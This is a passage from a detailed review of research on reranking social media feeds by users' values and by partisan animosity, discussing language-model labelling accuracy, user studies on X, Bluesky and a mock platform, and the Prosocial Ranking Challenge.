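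Kotte tried prompts that stressed safety and fairness, described the model as a labelling function, or let the model reason briefly before answering. None fixed the errors across all three models. Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion fell to 37% under the safety prompt and rose to 54% when it could reason first, so the wording alone changed the result by 17 percentage points.

Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, tested models' own opinions rather than their labels. They gave several popular models the questions from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice tool. The answers were closest to those of left-leaning parties, especially for the larger models, and they changed with the language of the questions. A model that leans left in its own answers may still label other people's posts fairly, but the result is a reason to check whether it does.

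Cultural bias is harder to judge because the tests of the three reranking systems used English-language posts or American raters. These tests cannot show whether the model would identify respect or humility as people in Lagos or Seoul would. Jia and colleagues warn that a model that interprets a community's speech poorly may also miss antidemocratic speech from that community.

A label may change from one run to the next, even with the same model and prompt. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran GPT-4o at a setting that allows considerable randomness, so the same post can get a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. For Alexandria, Kolluri and colleagues used the setting with the least randomness.

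### What newer models change

All three systems use models from 2023 and 2024. The latest models are far more capable and should make fewer basic reading errors, such as taking a joke literally or attributing a quotation to the person criticizing it. They also follow detailed instructions better, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the YouTube test by Ghasemian and colleagues. A designer could therefore give them a longer definition that, for example, distinguishes reporting hostility from expressing it.

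A more capable model cannot resolve disagreements among raters. If half of them see humility in a post and half do not, any single label will contradict half of them. Designers also cannot assume that political lean will disappear as models grow, since Exler and colleagues found more of it in the larger models.

Replacing the model can also change what a feed penalizes, even when the stated value stays the same. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with the manual total scores almost equally well, but GPT-4 was much better at recognizing support for violence and much worse at recognizing biased treatment of facts. A platform that upgrades its model would therefore have to compare the new model's labels with people's labels again, separately for each value.

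## User studies of what people want and whether they can set it

Engagement ranking uses people's reactions as a measure of what they want. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. They have traditionally trusted revealed preferences more, because survey answers can be poor predictors of behaviour. Reranking a feed by values that users choose relies on stated preferences, so the case for it depends on evidence that these differ from what people react to, and that people can set up a feed that reflects them.

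### The gap between reacting and wanting

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared stated and revealed preferences on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 US users, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the tweets and asked the user several questions about each, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

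Users preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones by only 0.06 SD, when the difference should have been much larger if engagement were a good guide to what people want. For political tweets, users rated Twitter's selection 0.18 SD below those in the chronological feed. The political tweets that Twitter selected expressed much more anger (0.75 SD). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents (0.24 SD each), and readers said they felt worse about the other party after reading them (0.17 SD). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks their feed.

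The chronological feed already reflects users' deliberate choices about whom to follow, and the extra anger was beyond what that feed contained. However, the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and people don't normally read a feed by rating twenty tweets in a row.

Surveys about feeds in general have had similar results. Milli and colleagues cite one in which US adults said that platforms amplify negative and hostile content but should not. People may answer such a question with what sounds respectable rather than what they want. Ratings of tweets from a person's own feed are better evidence, though not entirely free of this problem.

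*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults distinguished between posts that attract engagement and posts that belong in an ideal feed. They weighed trustworthiness against relevance and considered the feed as a whole, including its balance of perspectives, which a formula that scores posts one at a time cannot ensure.

### Ranking by what people say they want

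Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness.

Users had mostly rejected tweets from their political opponents, so the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own party. The new feed had about as many attacks on the other party as Twitter's feed did. Readers' feelings about the two parties after reading did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

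This result supports the argument that users will not correct a harm that falls on other people. But Milli and colleagues also tested a compromise that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other party. With three possible answers and about twenty tweets, at least seven tweets must share a score, so the tie-breaking rule has a lot of influence. The compromise greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side. A designer could therefore use a social value only to choose among posts that the user likes equally, and the user would lose little.

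The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement. With a larger pool, users might have found civil posts from the other side that they wanted to see.

### The values X promotes

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues made a similar comparison using Schwartz's 19 values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 US users of X, matching the population on ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts each person followed and from their "For You" feed. A language model trained on human ratings labelled the values in these posts, and the researchers estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in the "For You" feed.

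X gave the largest boost to conservation values, such as lawfulness, societal security and tradition, and a smaller one to openness to change. It demoted posts about self-enhancement and, more strongly, posts about self-transcendence, such as caring and equality.

The table shows the rank correlation between people's own priorities and the values in different sets of posts. A negative correlation means the two rankings tended to be opposed.

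| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts that X promoted from those accounts | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that fit their values, but X's selection from those accounts slightly favors posts that conflict with those values. Across all users, the correlation between their own values and those X's selection favors was a weak −0.15, and most of it came from Democrats. In a preregistered replication, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the evidence that X's ranking conflicts with users' values is consistent only for Democrats. Users in both parties overestimated how well the ranking fits their values. The values they thought X promotes correlated positively with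 their own.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the mismatch. Someone who values tolerance may reply to an intolerant post to object to it. The ranking model learns that this person replies to such posts and, because replies carry so much weight in X's formula, moves more of them up the feed. Ziv Epstein told Stanford (2026) that platforms in effect equate engagement with values, which he considers too simple.

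The evidence on replies is thin. The researchers recorded 961 reactions with value labels from 149 people over 24 hours, but only 6.8% of reactions were replies, which would be about 65. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had described X's feed differently, after adding up the values in people's "For You" feeds and giving more weight to posts near the top. Pleasure scored highest, followed by novelty, and values focused on the self scored far higher on average (4.14) than values focused on society (1.55). They see this as support for the claim that engagement ranking favours individualistic values. But unlike Epstein and colleagues, they had no unranked feed for comparison, so the result may only reflect how much people on X post about pleasure and novelty. The two findings are compatible, since pleasure can be the most common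 value in a feed while the ranking gives its biggest boost to a rarer one, such as lawfulness.

### What people choose from a library of values

For Alexandria, the browser extension with 78 values, Kolluri and colleagues first interviewed 12 people as they reranked their own X feeds. Participants started with one of the six source lists, without knowing about the larger library, and then tried all 78 values. Ten of the 12 preferred the full library, mostly because they could find a value closer to what they meant. But everyone used the full library second, after some practice.

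Many participants had no particular values in mind until they saw the list. One noticed "obedient", thought of videos about traditional wives and decided against it. Another got a lot of political posts after the first reranking, worked out which values might be responsible and lowered them. These people formed their preferences while using the tool.

In the experiment, 257 people had ten minutes to adjust their feeds. Of these, 44 were randomly assigned to the full library and the rest to one of the six lists. The table shows some of the results. Weights range from −1 to 1.

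| Value | Raised it (full library) | Lowered it (full library) | Average weight (full library) | Average weight (single list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 50% | 5% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Usefulness | 57% | 18% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Quality of content | 41% | 5% | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Honest | 39% | 11% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy | 39% | 9% | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Equality | 36% | 30% | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| A world at peace | 39% | 41% | −0.02 | 0.62 |
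| Restraint | 5% | 32% | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Spam, reposts, bots | 9% | 43% | −0.33 | −0.70 |

People wanted more honesty and accuracy on average, but about half of those with the full library left each of these values unchanged. Cheerfulness was more popular than either. In the full library, a value's average weight almost exactly equals the share of people who raised it minus the share who lowered it. For "Quality of content", for example, 41% minus 5% gives 0.36. Nearly everyone who changed a value must therefore have left its slider at or near full strength, in effect choosing only "more" or "less".

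The interface also influenced which values people chose. Alexandria shows new users five values to introduce them to the full library, and all five were among the eight that people used most. One of the five was "collectivism", which few people would probably have searched for.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the full library lets people be more precise. For example, the average weight on equality fell from 0.50 with the single list to 0.07 with the full library, and they suggest that people chose more specific values instead, such as compassion or broad-mindedness. But two thirds of the people with the full library still adjusted equality, and almost as many lowered it as raised it, so the low average mostly reflects disagreement. The weights differed significantly between the two conditions for 18 of the 78 values, and chance alone would produce about four such differences.

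The answers to an open question are better evidence for the larger library. Participants who had only a single list of values made 84 requests for values it lacked, and two coders agreed that the full library covered 55 of them. The requests it didn't cover included great wealth and "queerness". But participants with the full library adjusted an average of about 38 values, and people would probably struggle to predict what a feed with that many settings would contain.

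### Whether people recognize the feed they asked for

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could tell a value-ranked feed from X's own. In their first experiment, in March 2025, 141 people answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values. They then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, both made from about 270 posts that X had selected for them. One contained the 20 posts that most strongly expressed one of the person's top values, and the other contained X's top 20. Each person judged which feed had more content reflecting that value, and did this for four different values.

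Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognize the feed, they recognized it in about half of the trials. Results varied widely from one value to another.

| Value | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 4 | 100% |
| Lawfulness | 16 | 93.8% |
| Connection to nature | 10 | 90.0% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% |
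| Equality | 55 | 89.1% |
| Independent thoughts | 84 | 72.6% |
| Independent actions | 71 | 62.0% |
| Respect | 17 | 47.1% |

The extremes come from small samples. Four people guessing about power would all be right one time in 16, and the confidence interval for respect runs from 24% to 71%. (The 100% is for power in the paper's results table but for connection to nature in its main text.) The difference between caring and independent actions is more reliable. People may find caring easier to understand, and X's feed may already contain so many posts about independence and novelty that ranking by these values changes little.

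A person may answer wrongly because they misunderstood the value, the model mislabelled posts, or there were too few suitable posts. The task was also easier than recognizing a change in daily use, because picking 20 posts out of 270 replaces most of what a person sees, while Alexandria has only about 70 posts to reorder.

In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves and watched the feed change. Depending on the group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all 19. They then tried to identify their feed in four comparisons using new posts. People who had changed one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people who had changed more. On the same assumption about guessing, the first group truly recognized their feed in 45% of trials and the second in 23%.

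The drop came with the second slider, and further sliders made little difference. The researchers found this in an exploratory comparison of one slider against several, after their test for a steady decline found no significant trend. They also ran a smaller check that replaced X's order with a random order of the same posts. People with all 19 sliders were right 69.4% of the time in that check, compared with 61.0% against X's order. X's ranking may therefore already reflect a little of what people ask for, which would make the two feeds harder to tell apart.

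Participants didn't find 19 sliders significantly more work than one. Some who were limited to fewer sliders complained that they had to leave out values that mattered to them, and some with all 19 felt overwhelmed. Kolluri and colleagues also had language models try to identify Alexandria's value-ranked feed, and the models succeeded 71.3% of the time. Reranking by many values can thus leave a pattern that software detects more easily than people do.

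### How much the order changes

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how far the new feeds departed from X's. Tau is the share of post pairs that the two feeds put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. It is 1 for identical feeds, −1 for exactly reversed feeds and about 0 for unrelated feeds. For the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, tau averaged 0.06, which means the two feeds agreed on the order of about 53% of pairs. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

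The near-zero tau shows that value-based reranking changes the order of posts almost completely, even for people who might have expected a small adjustment. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want, but the tau alone cannot establish this, because sorting the posts alphabetically would also give a tau near zero. It also describes only the order of posts that X had already selected, and X may take account of people's values when it selects them.

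Ranking feeds by people's settings increased content expressing self-transcendence the most and openness to change nearly as much, while self-enhancement and conservation gained far less. Users were thus asking for more posts about the welfare of others, and Epstein and colleagues found that X demoted such posts.

People's slider settings only partly followed their personal values, with an average correlation of 0.39 between the sliders and the questionnaire. Thirteen people who thought aloud while using the sliders gave some reasons. One raised the achievement slider to get posts about AI. Another cared about nature but lowered that slider, expecting Twitter discussions of it to bring out the worst in people. A feed set from a values questionnaire would not have matched what either of them wanted.

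### Describing a feed in words

Sliders make users express what they want in terms someone else chose. With a language model, people can describe the feed in their own words, but they may leave out what matters most. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an interview helps. They asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. Half then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they wanted in a post. The others wrote a second description on their own, with a list of similar points to consider.

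The system filtered and ranked real Bluesky posts using each description. Participants rated the top 20 posts from their first and second descriptions and said which feed they preferred.

| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview also raised the share of posts people liked from 50% to 56% and lowered the share they disliked from 28% to 22%. Written guidance did not significantly change the ratings, so the interview questions seem to have helped more than the extra thought about what to include.

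The model's questions were often about a missing fact, such as the location when one person wanted news about "my community". Another person asked for sports updates and got mostly soccer until the interview revealed an interest in American football, baseball, basketball and mixed martial arts. A list of values could not have captured these preferences, which few people would call values.

Nearly three in ten people still preferred the feed from their first, unaided description. Some found the interview feed repetitive. Others had added so many conditions that few posts met them all. One Star Wars fan, for example, got less Star Wars in the interview feed than in the first. The interview also made people harder to please, since they gave lower ratings even to the posts from their first description.

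Popowski and colleagues compared two feeds that users had described themselves, and the result favours interviews over unaided descriptions. Because neither feed used engagement, the comparison does not show whether people would prefer either one to the feed a platform gives them now.

### Enjoying a feed and being better off

People can recognize a feed without benefiting from it. For example, someone can correctly identify the feed with more humility in it and still find it dull. Participants in the Schwartz experiments also received a bonus for four correct answers, so they had a reason to study the posts more closely than they would in ordinary use.

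A study that measures only clicks or enjoyment can favor a recommendation system that users value less in other ways. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind, such as a sensational opinion piece, and enjoyed it more. With the second kind, such as even-handed reporting, they felt that their time was better spent and that the company had their interests at heart, and they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

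The experiments with value sliders and written descriptions were too short to measure such effects. Alexandria's participants had ten minutes, the Schwartz experiments took a single session, and the Bluesky study lasted about 40 minutes. People may like having control on the first day and never change the settings again, or ask for posts that express wisdom and return to X's own ranking a week later. Kolluri and colleagues raise this last possibility and note that it would support the platforms' claim that users prefer engagement ranking.

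Platforms have longer experience with a simpler kind of stated preference, asking users how interested they are in a particular post. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using such surveys in ranking can make users more likely to return. Asking people what they want can therefore be good for business, at least when the question is about a single post rather than a value such as tolerance.

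## Experiments on partisan animosity, from the laboratory to X

A feed that matches what its user asked for may not change how that user feels about political opponents. Two overlapping teams that included Michael Bernstein at Stanford ran randomized experiments to test whether reordering posts affects those feelings, first on a mock platform in 2023 and then on X in the summer of 2024.

### Seven conditions on a mock platform

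For *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia and colleagues built PolitiFeed, a website that looked like a social network and showed real political posts from public Facebook pages. In March 2023 they ran an experiment with 1,380 Americans who supported or leaned toward one of the two main parties. They randomly assigned each person to one of seven groups. People in six of the groups each read 60 posts, which took about seven minutes on average, and the seventh group saw no posts.

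Three of the feeds served as comparisons. One ranked posts by likes, comments and shares, one put the newest posts first, and one balanced posts from left and right. The other three used the AAPA scores that two annotators had assigned by hand. The downranking feed put the highest-scoring posts at the bottom, the removal feed replaced them with pro-democratic posts, and the warning feed blurred them until the reader clicked.

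Afterwards everyone rated the other party on a feeling thermometer. Animosity is 100 minus that rating. The table shows the difference in animosity between each group and the people who had read the engagement feed. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two conditions had the same effect.

| Condition | Difference in degrees | Difference in SD | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
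| Downranking | −4.97 | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| Removal | −4.48 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Content warning | −3.21 | −0.18 | 0.10 |
| Balanced | −0.95 | −0.06 | 0.65 |
| Chronological | −4.82 | −0.23 | 0.02 |
| No feed | −8.07 | −0.40 | below 0.001 |

Downranking lowered animosity by about five degrees compared with engagement ranking, but people who had read nothing had the least animosity. Reading popular political posts seems to have made people about eight degrees more hostile, and downranking seems to have prevented some of this increase. Participants did not rate the other party before reading, so the experiment cannot show that any feed made them friendlier than before.

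The chronological feed did as well as the downranking feed, with a difference of only 0.17 degrees, and participants were about equally satisfied with both. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that engagement ranking may pose the greatest risk. The result complicates the case for value-based reranking, since sorting posts by date requires neither a language model nor a decision about values.

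The evidence from this first experiment is also weaker than the p-values suggest. Jia and colleagues planned to correct for the number of comparisons, but the published p-values look uncorrected. A difference of 4.97 degrees with the reported standard error of 2.11 gives a p-value of 0.02 before correction. The seven conditions make 21 pairs, and after correcting for all of them, only the group without a feed would differ significantly from the engagement group.

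People who got the warning feed felt more strongly than the others that the platform threatened free expression, by 0.57 to 0.77 SD. The warnings worked less well for Republicans than for Democrats. Downranking and removal raised no such concern, but participants had never seen PolitiFeed before and couldn't know that anyone had moved or replaced its posts. Users of a real platform that announced the same policy might react differently.

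None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept an election defeat. Jia and colleagues had predicted that three would. The average support score was already low, at about 16 out of 100, and earlier research had found such support harder to change quickly than animosity.

### GPT-4's labels instead of human ones

A platform can't have trained annotators read every post, so Jia and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a substitute. After checking its ratings against the manual ones, they repeated the experiment in June 2023 with 558 new participants and three feeds. Average animosity was 74.8 degrees with the engagement feed, 69.0 with downranking by manual scores (0.27 SD lower) and 69.3 with downranking by GPT-4's scores (0.25 SD lower).

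This time the p-values, 0.02 and 0.036, are about the same as those calculated from the group averages after correcting for three comparisons, so the replication is firmer evidence than the original experiment. It also suggests that GPT-4's mistakes on individual attitudes did little harm, presumably because only a post's total score affected its place in the feed.

In both experiments, Jia and colleagues found a significant effect of downranking among weak partisans but not among strong ones, and concluded that the feeds mainly affect weak partisans. The figures for downranking do not clearly support this, because the effects in the first experiment differed little, at 0.29 SD for weak partisans and 0.22 SD for strong ones. The difference was larger for the removal feed, at 0.42 SD for weak partisans and 0.14 SD for strong ones. Jia and colleagues did not preregister these analyses.

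PolitiFeed differed from an ordinary feed in two ways that probably enlarged the effects. Every post was political, compared with about 6% on Twitter and 2% on Facebook, according to research that Jia and colleagues cite. Participants also rated the other party within minutes of reading. But everyone in the same condition got the same feed. A real platform selects posts that each user is likely to react to, so its most provocative posts may affect that user more.

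### Two parallel trials on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on people's own X feeds, using the browser extension and the eight-attitude classifier. It appeared in *Science* a year after the preprint.

The researchers recruited participants from two online survey panels between July 7 and August 14, 2024. During those weeks, someone tried to assassinate Donald Trump, and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. Participants had to identify as Democrats or Republicans and use X in a desktop browser. The extension collected about 180 posts from each person's feed, and the researchers accepted only people for whom at least 5% of those posts were political. Of the 1,662 people who qualified, 1,256 finished the study, and dropout rates were similar in the treatment and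 control groups.

One trial, with 727 people, reduced exposure to AAPA posts, and the other, with 529, increased it. Each had its own control group. Nobody's feed changed for the first three days, which provided a baseline for each person. The treatment groups then had altered feeds for seven days, and everyone answered a final survey the day after.

The researchers also placed short surveys inside the feed. These looked like posts with a yellow background and asked people to use a slider to rate their feelings toward the other party, or how angry, sad, calm or excited they were. In the reduced-exposure trial, a survey appeared just below the position of one of the flagged posts, so the control group answered right after an AAPA post, while the treatment group answered at the same point in the feed with that post gone. Participants answered about 13 questions on the other party over the ten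 days.

### How much exposure changed

The treatment group saw 91.2% fewer AAPA posts than the control group in the first trial and 23.1% more in the second. During the baseline period, participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, and about a tenth of the posts in their feeds were AAPA. On these averages, a person would see about 17 AAPA posts a day. The first trial kept about 15 of them out of view, and the second added about four.

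The extra posts came from other participants' feeds and differed from the posts people usually saw. The extension chose them at random from the 100 with the highest AAPA scores in the previous 24 hours. Jia told Northeastern Global News, in *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*, that the team removed nothing, partly to avoid concerns about censorship. That is true of both trials, but the second also added posts, so it tested more than a change of order.

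### Effects on warmth and emotion

The table gives the effects that Piccardi and colleagues reported in their preprint, with 95% confidence intervals. All four questions used scales from 0 to 100. In the *Science* article, they again reported that both changes in warmth exceeded two degrees.

| Outcome | Less AAPA | More AAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, final survey | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
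| Warmth toward the other party, inside the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, inside the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, inside the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

People felt warmer toward the other party when they saw fewer AAPA posts and colder when they saw more. The effect on the final survey was less than half the five-degree effect on PolitiFeed. This is unsurprising, since two thirds of what participants saw on X was not political and they answered the final survey a day later.

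Seeing about four more AAPA posts a day appears to have changed people's feelings as much as seeing 15 fewer. The added posts may have had more influence because they were more extreme than usual. The similarity could also be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the second trial includes a cooling of only about half a degree, the change expected if the effect were proportional to the change in exposure.

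Changes in exposure affected people's anger and sadness while they used the feed but had no significant effect on calm or excitement. In Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025), Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist on the team, says that polarizing posts can hijack people's attention by making them feel bad immediately.

The final survey showed no significant change in emotions, and Piccardi and colleagues concluded that the effects were probably short-lived. But according to the documentation in the data files for *Reranking partisan animosity*, the survey asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media in the past week, from "never" to "all the time", rather than how they felt when they took it. That was the week their feeds had changed. People may have forgotten the difference, the five-point scale may have been too coarse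 to detect it, or their use of other platforms may have diluted it.

Piccardi and colleagues equated the changes in warmth to about three years of the long rise in partisan animosity in the United States. This implies that Americans' feelings toward the other party have cooled by about 0.7 degrees a year. The comparison helps readers judge the size of the changes, but a change that people report one day after a week-long experiment may disappear, while the national trend has lasted for decades.

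### How firm the estimates are

Both confidence intervals from the final survey come close to zero, so neither trial would be strong evidence alone. They are more convincing together because they involved different people and the researchers had predicted the direction of each effect. If AAPA posts had no effect, each trial would have had a one-in-40 chance of a significant result in the predicted direction, and the chance of both producing one would have been one in 1,600.

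The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers used a pilot study of 70 people to plan for a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees, but the results varied more than they had planned for. With intervals this wide, a trial would detect a true effect of that size only a little more than half the time. Experiments with so little power tend to overestimate the effects they detect, so the true change may be smaller than two degrees, and an exact repetition could easily find nothing significant.

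The method could also work considerably better for one party than the other without this experiment revealing it. Piccardi and colleagues detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans in how they responded, and news reports called the effect bipartisan, but only 425 participants were Republicans, spread over two trials with two groups each. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the effect of reduced exposure would have had to differ between the parties by about four degrees, twice the average effect, for the difference to be statistically significant.

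Other researchers can check much of this because the team released its data and code in December 2025. The team left out participants' ages to protect their privacy, so a few results, including some comparisons between subgroups, do not replicate exactly. The team reports that its main conclusions are the same with and without age.

### Hostility or politics in general

AAPA posts are political, so moving them down the feed also reduces how much politics a person sees. Before the intervention, political posts made up about 32% of what participants viewed. If other posts filled the gaps in proportion, about 25% of the reduced-exposure feed would have been political. The increased-exposure feed had more politics as well as more hostility.

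People may therefore have felt warmer partly because they thought less about politics. The result for the PolitiFeed group that saw no feed makes this plausible. Neither trial included a group for whom the extension moved the same number of civil political posts, which would have separated the two explanations. PolitiFeed offers some evidence that hostility also matters, because all of its feeds were entirely political and downranking still reduced animosity compared with engagement ranking.

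In an exploratory analysis of which attitudes mattered most, Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw a higher proportion of posts expressing partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship or biased evaluation of politicized facts felt colder toward the other party at the end of the experiment. The experiment did not randomize each attitude separately, so people with such feeds may have differed in other ways. Still, none of the three attitudes is openly antidemocratic, so the experiment is better evidence about hostile partisan talk than about attacks on democracy.

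Feeling warmer toward opponents also doesn't necessarily make people more committed to democracy. On PolitiFeed, animosity fell but support for undemocratic practices stayed the same. Participants in the X experiment answered questions about undemocratic practices, violence and trust before and after it, but the main published findings are about warmth and emotions.

### Time spent on X

In the preprint, the researchers found no statistically significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how often they liked and reposted. The published article, however, reported that people with less AAPA in their feeds spent somewhat less time on X and viewed and liked fewer posts, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. They also reacted to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw.

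The finding about time fits other evidence. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and people spent less time there and saw fewer advertisements. The higher rate of reactions is less certain. In the preprint, the treatment group liked a smaller share of the posts they viewed than the control group did (4.15% against 4.96%), so the result may depend on the method of analysis.

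The experiment may also understate how much a platform's usage would fall. The researchers asked participants to visit X daily, emailed them a reminder every evening and paid them $20 at the end. People without these incentives might have cut back more when their feeds became less provocative.

In an exploratory analysis for the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but AAPA posts got no more than milder political ones. ScienceBlog concludes that hostility keeps people on the platform, but downranking AAPA posts may reduce activity because it leaves less politics in the feed. If so, a platform could make up some of the loss by adding civil political posts.

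### Who took part, and what they noticed

The sample was well suited to detecting an effect but not to estimating its size across X. The 5% requirement excluded about a quarter of the people screened, and people with little politics in their feeds have few AAPA posts that reranking could move down. The researchers also excluded people who used X only on a phone. Two thirds of participants were Democrats. In an additional analysis, the researchers weighted the sample to match X users by party, education and race, but these weights cannot correct for differences in political interest or between phone and desktop use.

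People who guess what researchers hope to find may adjust their answers to please them. Participants knew their feeds might change, but not in which direction, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. In the final survey, 74.2% said the extension had not affected their experience on X, and others described changes the researchers had not made.

This is reassuring, though noticing a change is different from guessing a study's purpose. Participants who were repeatedly asked about the other party could tell that the topic was political feeling, but the control groups saw the same questions, so knowing the topic could not by itself create a difference between the groups. To bias the results, participants would also have had to work out whether their own feed had become more or less hostile, and few seem to have done so.

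The experiment's short length is a more serious limitation. The researchers measured warmth the day after the last altered feed and did not contact participants again. They point out that a platform using this ranking would apply it continuously, but the effect could still grow over months, stay at two degrees or fade as people get used to their new feeds. The later six-month experiment found no effects in its in-feed surveys, according to Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

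### The commentary in *Science* and the contrast with Facebook

Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker of NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) wrote a commentary accompanying the article. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) outlines their case for the method. Platforms rarely cooperate with experiments, and one that does may later change so much that the findings no longer apply. An extension lets researchers repeat the experiment without asking the platform.

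Allen and Tucker are more cautious about the result itself. According to a summary of their commentary, *Platform-independent experiments on social media*, they ask what a change of two points on a 100-point scale means in practice. They also stress that X has moderated posts more loosely since Elon Musk bought it, so a finding there may not apply to other platforms. Beckwith quotes them in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* as writing that one study "will never be the final word".

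They also compare the experiment with large studies that researchers ran with Meta during the 2020 election, which found no detectable effect on polarization from giving Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed or fewer posts from like-minded sources. Two computer scientists interpret this contrast differently in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo thinks the new result directly challenges the Meta studies. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome thinks it helps explain them, because changing the political balance of a feed often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect.

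Quattrociocchi's explanation is more convincing, since the experiments changed different things on different platforms, four years apart. But it leaves unexplained why a chronological feed reduced animosity as much as downranking did on PolitiFeed but had no detectable effect on Facebook. Piccardi and colleagues did not include a chronological group on X, so it is unclear whether people there would have warmed to the other party just as much if the extension had sorted their posts by date.

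## The six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five ranking algorithms, or rankers, on Facebook, Reddit and X, while the ten-day experiment tested one way of reordering posts on one platform. Stray and colleagues changed the feeds of 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. Polarization fell slightly, but people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

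### An open competition

In January 2024, Stray and colleagues offered $60,000 in prizes for better ranking algorithms through the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, judged by a panel of experts. It received 21 entries, and eight became finalists. Several finalists planned to demote posts such as expressions of moral outrage or links to unreliable news sites. One planned to discourage people from scrolling further once the good posts had run out.

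How many rankers the organizers could test depended on how many participants they could recruit. They settled on three winners, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, and all three add posts to the feed. The organizers chose two more rankers themselves, both based on classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. Without these two, the experiment would not have tested reordering on its own.

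### How the five rankers work

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Basis for choosing posts |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reorders posts and comments | Jigsaw's scores for six constructive qualities |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Reorders posts and comments | The same scores, minus scores for nine hostile qualities |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political 20% of posts | GPT-4o's judgment of whether a post contradicts political stereotypes |
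| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts about politics and social issues, and adds more if there are few | GPT-4o-mini's guess at whether both parties' supporters would value a post |
| Add News | Adds news, up to 15% of the feed | A list of reliable outlets, matched to the user's topics |

The two Jigsaw rankers use Perspective API, a service that scores text sent by other programs. Jigsaw built it to detect toxic comments and later added "bridging" qualities such as curiosity and respect by training a language model on people's ratings of 11,973 comments from sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia and *The New York Times*. In tests, a comment with a given quality outscored one without it 86% to 97% of the time, depending on the quality. The researchers left out a classifier for nuance because it mostly detected comment length.

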